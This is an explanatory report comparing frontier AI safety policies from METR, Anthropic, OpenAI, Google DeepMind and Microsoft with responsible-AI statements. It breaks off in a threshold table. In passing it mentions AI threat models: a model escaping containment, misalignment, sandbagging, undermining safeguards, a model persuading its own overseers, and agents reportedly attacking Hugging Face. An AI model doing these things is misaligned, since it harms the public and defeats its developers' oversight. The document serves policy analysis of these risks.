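# Frontier AI safety policies: what they should contain and how they differ from responsible-AI statements

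## What a frontier safety policy is and where the idea came from

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, what protection each capability requires, and what it will do if that protection is missing. Some companies and laws use the term "frontier safety framework" or "frontier AI framework" instead. The idea came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy in September 2023, and by METR's count twelve companies had one by December 2025.

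METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) defines the policies as protocols that leading companies adopt to keep the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level. In the March 2025 edition, METR noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so in practice each company picks its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers' documents, does not refer to acceptable risk in its description and calls them policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

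### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. That level keeps rising, so a model that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify. Laws need a firmer definition, so they set a threshold for the computing power used in training.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or of damage on a comparable scale, but policies differ on how large the harm must be, so two companies can both promise to prevent catastrophe and mean events of quite different size. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) meant events on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no such figures. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global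 systems, and Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. OpenAI now mostly writes of "severe harm".

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with a model, and by which steps. For example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist without laboratory training through biology protocols in detail. METR found that the three most common threat models in the published policies were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive faster.

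An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, monitoring its users, or guarding its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters or monitoring.

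That last point is why the policies treat training, internal deployment and release as separate steps. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it. It often begins well before the public sees the model, and sometimes the model is never released. In 2023 Anthropic divided the dangers into deployment risks, which come from people using a model, and containment risks, which come from possessing one. For example, a thief could take the model, or it could escape on its own during internal use. A filter on the public product would not prevent theft or escape, so a company may need strong security while it is still training a model, even if it has no plans to sell it.

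The first version of OpenAI's policy set separate thresholds for deployment and development. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, and scored each model before and after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower. It could continue developing a model that scored high, but had to stop developing one that scored critical.

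### The if-then form

The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have Y in place before doing Z". In the standard example, if a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, then certain safeguards must be in place before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a promise of this kind. It applies to any model that gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

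The promise has four parts. Most of the detail below comes from METR's original proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which works through the biological example.

- The trigger is the capability itself, here the ability to make up for the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks.
- The test is how the company finds out whether its model has the capability. It might put questions from biologists to the model, or run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it.
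- The required protection has two halves in METR's sketch. No user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with bioweapons, and security is good enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights or get around the restrictions.
- The consequence is what happens if the protection is missing. Without reliable control over use, the company does not deploy the model, even internally. Without adequate security, it locks up the weights as well as it can and builds no further models with that capability until its security has caught up.

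A policy can fail at any one of these points even when the others look fine. If the test is too weak to bring out what the model can do, the company can keep its promise and still release a dangerous model, because testing never found that the "if" condition was met. If the document has no consequence in it, it only describes the company's safety work. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't commit the company to do anything when the work falls behind.

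On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. Under the 2025 text, a "High" capability calls for safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development, while a "Critical" one calls for safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not the company intends to release the model.

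### From a proposal to company policies, 2023–2024

METR, then called ARC Evals, began consulting with companies on what it named responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. METR says an RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. "Scaling" means increasing the capabilities of AI systems, whether through more computing power or better methods. METR credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with many of the ideas behind RSPs.

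METR asked for five components: limits, evaluation, protections, response and accountability. The first four match the trigger, test, protection and consequence above. Accountability covers measures that make the other four believable, such as ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its promises, opportunities for third-party criticism, and a rule against rushed or opaque policy changes.

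Part of the appeal was political. Some people thought AI extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it far too early to worry. METR argued that both camps could support a promise to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared and to continue if they did not. It conceded that this argument holds only if the tests for those capabilities are accurate. METR called the science of these evaluations very new and did not claim that anyone would manage to build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms.

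The idea also faced the obvious objection that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. METR responded with an escape clause that would, in some scenarios, let a company keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted the other ways of preventing it. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities plainly that its scaling was no longer safe. For a capability that could cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might instead commit the developer to an indefinite pause. How much room to leave for competition has remained the hardest question about these policies. Anthropic answered it differently when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, which a later section discusses.

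Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation. Anthropic had drawn on METR's ideas and credited it for them. It based its "AI Safety Levels" on US biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Anthropic put its then-current models at level 2, defined level 3, and promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It admitted that this amounted to "building the airplane while flying it". Its central commitment was to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level.

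Governments took up the idea within weeks. The British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies, and in October 2023 it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which set out possible practices and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. One practice was "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) explains the term as setting increasing levels of risk, based roughly on a model's size or capabilities, with stricter responses at each level. In its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies.

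OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It is built around "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes steps to reduce it.

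### The Seoul commitments

Companies had acted separately until 21 May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

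Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the companies must do and, through the framework, show that they have done:

- assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
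- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples;
- explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep the risk within the thresholds;
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- keep improving their ability to do all this, and assign people and resources to it;
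- report publicly on how they carry the commitments out, except where that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society;
- explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework.

The Seoul text uses the same if-then form but starts from risk, whereas METR had started from capabilities. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. This gives companies a lot of latitude, and the words "if at all" give them more, since a company could satisfy the last item by explaining that no outsider is involved. The text also provides no penalty for a company that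 publishes nothing.

Several signatories have published nothing that qualifies. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, from the same companies it had counted in March, just after the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had no framework when it was written: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two published documents that METR does not count among the twelve: IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

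Some of the twelve lack core parts of a frontier safety policy. In December 2025, METR counted only nine with capability thresholds and only eight with conditions for halting a model's development. Cohere's has neither, and no conditions for halting deployment. It deals largely with risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

### The current policies

This report uses seven of these policies as its main examples. Companies revise them often, so a claim about any of them needs a date.

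| Company | Policy | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, of 15 April 2025; OpenAI announced plans to revise it in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, as of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | as of December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | as of December 2025 |
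| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | as of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | as of December 2025 |

The December 2025 entries come from METR, and any of those companies may have changed its policy since. These policies can change quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's position is the most unsettled. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing framework. OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, which has the same name as Microsoft's policy and is meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European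 Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

### Why companies publish them

A company could follow rules like these without showing them to anyone. The developers and METR have given four main reasons for publishing.

The most ambitious aim of a frontier safety policy is to bind the company itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. METR hoped such a promise would change a company's priorities, because a developer that wants to keep scaling must first get its security and other protections working. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the successes of the policy's earlier versions, though this is a self-assessment. The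 weakness of a voluntary policy is that the company can rewrite it.

Publishing the policies also informs outsiders. OpenAI writes about sharing what it learns so that society can make well-informed choices about new risks. It is doubtful how well the policies do this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

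Anthropic also says it wanted to offer a framework that others might draw on, and in the first version of its policy OpenAI encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. The idea did spread, but pressure from governments probably contributed at least as much as the companies' example. METR's August 2024 comparison covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its March 2025 edition added the other nine companies, at about the time of the deadline that the companies had accepted in Seoul.

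The last reason is to give lawmakers a draft. METR saw the policies as a testbed for later regulation, since regulators could adopt practices that companies had already tried and hire the people who had run them. It never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and in October 2023 it edited its proposal to make this clearer, after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for law. This hope has largely come true, as California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

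## How it differs from a responsible-AI statement

Companies published documents on AI ethics years before METR proposed its if-then commitments. A responsible-AI statement sets out a company's general principles or standards for ethical AI, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and applies them across its products. A frontier safety policy covers a few severe risks from the company's most capable models. Several companies publish both, and the titles don't reliably show which is which because companies use the word "framework" for either kind.

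### What responsible-AI statements contain

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covers 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. The documents include OpenAI's charter and principles from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

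The three researchers identified eleven principles across the 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents often named the same principles but differed on what they mean, why they matter, which issues and people they apply to, and how to carry them out. For example, few documents define responsibility. Some assign it to developers, others to designers, "institutions" or "industry", and they disagree on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The principles can also conflict. Removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, while respecting privacy means giving people more control over their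 data. The researchers found it unclear which principle should take priority in such cases and who should enforce any of them.

Harm in the 84 documents mainly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, which are mostly not the harms that frontier policies address. A few documents mentioned cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, but the researchers' account does not include mass-casualty catastrophe as a category.

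Later reviews covered more documents. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) examined 200, while *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* examined 112 from 25 countries and found meaningful differences between the three sectors. Jobin and colleagues had already noted one such difference in 2019. Proposals for transparency audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

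### Mittelstadt's argument that principles are not enough

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that medicine's ethical principles work because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks four of those institutions. The paper observes that AI principles had converged on a set closely resembling the four classic principles of medical ethics, which made them look credible because principles have shaped how doctors behave.

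1. **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Users therefore depend on developers' consciences, fear of bad publicity and public outcry.
2. **Professional history and norms.** Medicine worked out its standards over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with no shared account of what a good developer does, and they may never see the effects of their decisions.
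3. **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Medicine has ethics committees, licensing schemes and a body of precedent for hard cases. AI development has no tested equivalent. People can reasonably hold different views of what "fairness" requires, so agreement on the word does not justify any particular design requirement.
4. **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. A software engineer generally needs no licence, so expulsion from a professional body does not end a career.

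Mittelstadt concluded that shared principles cannot guarantee ethical AI, and that a company can improve its reputation by signing up to vague ones without giving anything up. The best evidence is a meta-analysis he cites, which found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organizations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

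The argument is an analogy, so its strength depends on whether these four things are really what made principles work in medicine. Mittelstadt himself grants that principles have not been an unqualified success there. Even if the argument holds, principles could still be useful without guaranteeing anything. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that critics find them vague but proposes internal audits in which a company checks a system against its own declared principles before deployment. This gives the principles a practical use, although the company is still assessing itself.

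Frontier safety policies can be seen as an attempt to fix the third weakness. They replace a broad value with a specific capability, a test for it and a response. But they do not give developers a fiduciary duty or a professional tradition, and no outside body penalizes a developer for breaking a voluntary policy, so a frontier policy can guarantee very little by itself. Mittelstadt's conclusion is a reason to enforce both frontier policies and responsible-AI statements.

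### Microsoft's standard and its frontier policy

Microsoft is the most useful example because its responsible-AI document is unusually detailed. Version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, released in June 2022, groups seventeen goals under six principles and lists the steps product teams must take for each goal (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft said in its announcement that the standard went beyond the high-level principles that had dominated the field.

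Microsoft first published its frontier policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025. The February 2026 revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks that Microsoft tracks. METR examined an earlier version in December 2025.

| | Responsible AI Standard, version 2 (June 2022) | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Worse service for some groups, unfair allocation of opportunities, stereotyping, unreliability, failures of privacy, security and accessibility | Threats to national security and large-scale public safety: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
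| Systems covered | All AI systems, though some goals apply only to certain types | Microsoft's most advanced models, including those that frontier AI laws cover and some that it has heavily fine-tuned |
| What triggers action | A stage in the product's life, a new use, the yearly review, or a missed target | Strong results on general benchmarks, then a "High" or "Critical" rating for a dangerous capability |
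| What action follows | Review, redesign, a plan for managing the gap, notice to customers, sometimes withdrawal | Stronger security and safeguards, then a new test; a pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate the risk |
| Who decides | Reviewers named in the impact assessment, with the Office of Responsible AI involved in sensitive cases | The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
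| Evidence required | Tests against criteria that the team defines and documents | Tests that try to bring out the model's full ability, with ratings before and after safeguards |
| What an outsider could check | Customer documentation, including public "Transparency Notes" for some services | The published risk rating and evaluation information, minus what Microsoft withholds for safety or commercial reasons |

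Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a Microsoft system that recommends women less often than men. The standard lists employment among the areas where systems allocate opportunities, so Microsoft's team must set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, test for it, and rework the system to reduce the difference. The team must also tell customers about any differences that remain and the factors it thinks justify them. The frontier policy does not apply, however severe the discrimination is.

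Suppose a general-purpose model gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help in making and delivering a known chemical weapon. Microsoft's frontier policy rates that ability "High", so the company must tighten security, for example by encrypting the model's weights and restricting access to them. It must also add safeguards until a new test puts the rating at medium or low. The 2022 standard would still require an impact assessment, but it doesn't set a capability level for chemical weapons or include a test for one.

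The two documents also differ in what they allow when a safeguard falls short. If a system misses its targets for human oversight, Microsoft's 2022 standard requires the team to consult reviewers and write "a plan detailing how the gap will be managed until it can be closed". Shipping the product without a plan would break this rule. An employee or auditor with access to the files could spot the breach, but a customer could not, because the standard does not require Microsoft to publish the plan. A faulty product on the market would not prove a breach either, since the rule allows release while the gap is still open. A customer could, however, notice a missing Transparency Note, which the standard requires for platform services that Microsoft makes available to others.

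In its frontier policy, Microsoft promises that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until its mitigations are sufficient. A reader could recognize a breach if Microsoft released a model that its own published rating still put at "High" after safeguards. This promise is stronger and easier to check, but checking it depends on Microsoft's own rating. Microsoft is still researching how to test for loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the policy does not yet define risk levels that a reader could use to judge a release on either.

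Outsiders don't always get a better view of frontier safety work than of responsible-AI work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Certification offers some assurance about the company's processes, but a job applicant can't learn from it whether a particular system met its fairness target.

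### Google's principles and DeepMind's framework

Google's AI Principles are closer to what Mittelstadt criticized, but for almost seven years they included unusually firm promises. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, traces them to the 2018 outcry over Project Maven, Google's contract with the US Department of Defense. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

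The list had four items. *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles, well, it has others* quotes the one on weapons, which ruled out technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The others covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The surveillance item was narrower than the promise to avoid all surveillance that some press accounts later described.

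On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), the new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson, when asked for comment, pointed to a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

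Under the old wording, a contract to design a weapon would have broken the promise. People could have argued about a system's "principal purpose", but a reader would have known what to look for. The same contract might be consistent with the new wording, provided that Google considered its oversight appropriate. A critic would have to show that the oversight was inadequate, which is hard to do from outside and depends on what "appropriate" means. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That seems too harsh a description of Google's intentions, which nobody outside can see, but a fair one of what a reader could enforce.

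Google still dropped the promise, but the firm wording made the change obvious. Two weeks later, in a letter to Google's chief executive posted on the website of Senator Markey's office (2025), the signatories wrote that Google was "seemingly reversing a key promise". Few people would have noticed an equally large change in Google's conduct if it had only promised to act responsibly.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework differs from the 2018 list on most of the seven points. It covers severe harm from five sources, according to METR: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated machine-learning research; and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It applies to frontier models, whereas the principles cover Google's AI work generally. Its trigger is what a model can do, whatever Google built it for,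 while the 2018 list was based mainly on an application's effects and purpose.

DeepMind's framework is also more specific about evidence and response. DeepMind tests whether a model has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels, and METR counts the framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The 2018 list didn't specify a test or who would apply it, though its response, a refusal to build anything on the list, was stricter than any safeguard.

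Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, which METR examined in December 2025, sets one such level at the point where a model gives low- to medium-resourced actors "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds to expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is how much the model improves someone's chance of success, here compared with a world without generative AI. The clearest sign of a breach would be DeepMind admitting that a model had reached this level and then releasing it without the required safeguards. If DeepMind denied that the model had reached it, an outside critic would have to estimate the added harm and defend that figure, which is harder than showing that a company has built a weapon.

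The framework also does not replace the promise that Google withdrew. For example, none of its five risk areas covers selling a surveillance system to a government, and a model can be useful for surveillance without reaching any of the thresholds for severe harm.

### Hard cases

METR does not count the documents of two Seoul signatories, IBM and Samsung, as frontier safety policies. IBM summarized its existing practices, as METR puts it, "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". A reader could check whether such a summary is accurate, but it contains no promise about what IBM will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

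METR gives no reason for leaving out Samsung's on-device framework. It probably did so because a model small enough to run on a phone is usually much less capable than frontier models, so the framework covers a different set of systems.

METR warns that inclusion in its list is not an endorsement. The list includes Cohere, whose framework has no capability thresholds, and Nvidia, which names unlawful discrimination at scale as a potential frontier risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. METR notes that these two frameworks emphasize risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Some documents therefore fall between frontier safety policies and responsible-AI statements, so a reader has to look at individual clauses.

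Four other kinds of document are easy to confuse with a frontier safety policy, partly because they mention the same dangers:

- A usage policy tells customers what they may not do. Microsoft, for instance, prohibits the use of its generative AI services to harm people, including by deliberately misinforming or manipulating them. A customer who does so breaks the rule, but Microsoft does not.
- A system card reports the test results and safeguards for one model. It is often where a reader would find evidence that a company has kept or broken its frontier policy, but it makes no rules for the next model.
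- OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, such as which instructions to follow and which requests to refuse. If a model behaves otherwise, its training has fallen short of the company's aim.
- Anthropic's constitution for Claude does a similar job and sets out the values and character that the company wants the model to have. Anthropic uses it in training. It does not settle what Anthropic must do if the training fails.

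A frontier safety policy governs the developer's own decisions and has to cover what the developer will do if other safeguards fail. A company may tell customers not to make weapons and train its model to refuse to help with them, but it still needs to decide whether to release the model if people can easily get around both measures.

### What the broader documents cover

Frontier policies leave out most of the harm AI systems do to people in ordinary life. A threshold for biological weapons does not protect someone who loses a job, a loan or medical care because of a biased system. Responsible-AI statements at least mention these problems. Many of the documents Jobin and colleagues studied deal with discrimination and privacy, and those from public bodies particularly emphasise AI's effects on the labour market. The few that mention solidarity call for a strong social safety net.

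Some of the broader documents also contain operational requirements. Microsoft requires reviewers to approve an impact assessment before development starts. Teams must plan how to roll back a failing system and record how long the rollback would take. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for one of its intended uses, Microsoft must stop presenting it to customers as suitable for that use and tell current customers about the problem, fix it, or discontinue the system. These are effectively if-then rules, though Microsoft doesn't call them that. Precision therefore doesn't reliably distinguish frontier policies from responsible-AI statements, as Cohere's imprecise frontier framework also shows.

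The 2022 text is no longer Microsoft's standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" version with core requirements for all systems and further requirements for particular scenarios. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. These counts, reported by Microsoft itself, are evidence that the program is active, but they don't measure how often a review changed a product.

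### Whether attention to catastrophe displaces present harms

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Staff time, money and political attention are limited, and a company might prefer to discuss future dangers because addressing present harms can require it to change products that make money. On this view, a frontier safety policy could give a company a reputation for caution while it keeps selling discriminatory products.

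A company can have both kinds of policy, as Microsoft does. Its frontier policy states that wider risks fall under the company's general AI governance program, and that a model with a low or medium rating can be deployed only if it meets that program's requirements. A frontier model that passes its weapons tests can therefore still fail a review on other grounds. Some work, such as monitoring for abuse and providing channels for reporting incidents, serves both policies.

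This reply shows that displacement is not inevitable, but the critics' claim is about what companies tend to do. Settling it would require data on how staff and budgets moved after a company adopted a frontier policy, which Microsoft's review counts do not provide. Google's case is mixed evidence. The company published its frontier framework in May 2024 and dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance about nine months later. There is no sign that one caused the other, and Google's public explanation concerned democratic leadership in AI, but the framework did not protect the older commitments. It seems reasonable to treat displacement as a real risk in any company where the same people have to do both jobs, and to ask for both documents instead of accepting one as a substitute.

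### A test for any of these documents

Readers can test any of these documents, whatever its title, by asking whether it names a condition, an action and a decision-maker precisely enough for someone to recognize a breach.

Google's 2018 clause on weapons had a fairly clear condition and a very clear action, but no named decision-maker. Its 2025 replacement has no condition. Microsoft's rule about a plan for missed targets has a condition, an action and a named decision-maker, although only people inside the company could tell whether a team had followed it. Microsoft's promise to pause also has all three, but only for the capabilities whose risk levels the company has defined.

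Small differences in wording change what a company has committed to, as three frontier policies that METR quoted in December 2025 show. xAI described "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". The word "may" means that xAI could ignore even a numerical threshold without breaking a promise. Amazon wrote that when a model crosses a threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". This requires a specific team to act but does not define "appropriate". Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model is assessed to have reached its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The action is clear, but the sentence does not specify who makes the assessment, so a reader has to look for that elsewhere in the policy.

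## Capability thresholds and how they are written

A capability threshold describes a level of model ability at which a developer promises stronger protection. It is the "if" in an if-then commitment, so if its meaning is unclear, readers can't tell when the company has to act. Companies write thresholds in different ways, and some dangers have no threshold because the company decided not to track them.

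### Choosing which risks to cover

Every danger that a developer tracks needs its own tests, experts and safeguards, so there is a practical reason to keep the list short. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI says that it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
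- Severe: the harm would mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it after the triggering event.

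Three areas passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed the criteria.

A risk has to meet all five criteria. This makes the "measurable" criterion more questionable than it looks, because it can exclude a danger that is large but hard to test. For example, OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons in the first version of its framework but moved them to a list of "Research Categories" in the second. It explained that building a working weapon requires fissile material and specialized equipment, which a model can't supply, and that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk. The physical barriers are a reason to worry less, but the classification only makes it harder for OpenAI to know how much to worry.

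The Research Categories also include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). OpenAI promises to develop threat models and evaluations for all of these but has not set High or Critical thresholds for them.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. According to OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework*, the company now handles it through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and that the category does not meet all five of its criteria, but it did not specify which ones persuasion fails. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to AI persuasion but denied that this excuses the developer. He pointed to the "Critical"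 level in OpenAI's first version, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest.

If persuasion fails any of the criteria, it is probably the last one, because influence campaigns usually work slowly and other people can expose or answer them. This argument is decent for ordinary propaganda but much weaker for the level in the first version, since a model that could convince almost anyone could presumably also convince the people whose job is to restrain it. People can reasonably doubt that any model will reach that level, but keeping persuasion as a Research Category would have been a small burden for OpenAI.

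The subject returned under another name thirteen months later, when OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 listed "harmful manipulation" beside cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI defines the category as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and election interference. It probably added the category because it wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, and the European Union's code of practice names harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI sets three tiers for each of the other categories but no threshold for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework also counts smaller disasters as severe, starting at just over 50 deaths in one incident, a limit that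 a later section traces to the law.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although OpenAI tracks them and has already placed a model at its highest cyber level. These two leading developers work with similar technology but disagree about which dangers need a threshold, so a reader should first check which dangers a policy leaves out.

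### The four parts of a threshold

A misuse threshold usually combines the actor's level of skill, a baseline of what they could do without the model, the amount of help the model gives them, and the kind of harm it helps them cause. Changing any one of these moves the threshold. For example, a model that is useless to an experienced virologist might still greatly expand what a first-year student can do.

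The biological and chemical thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic look alike at first, but they differ on all four points.

| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, "Critical" | Anthropic, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | An expert, or a model working without human intervention | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs |
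| Baseline | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | None stated | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
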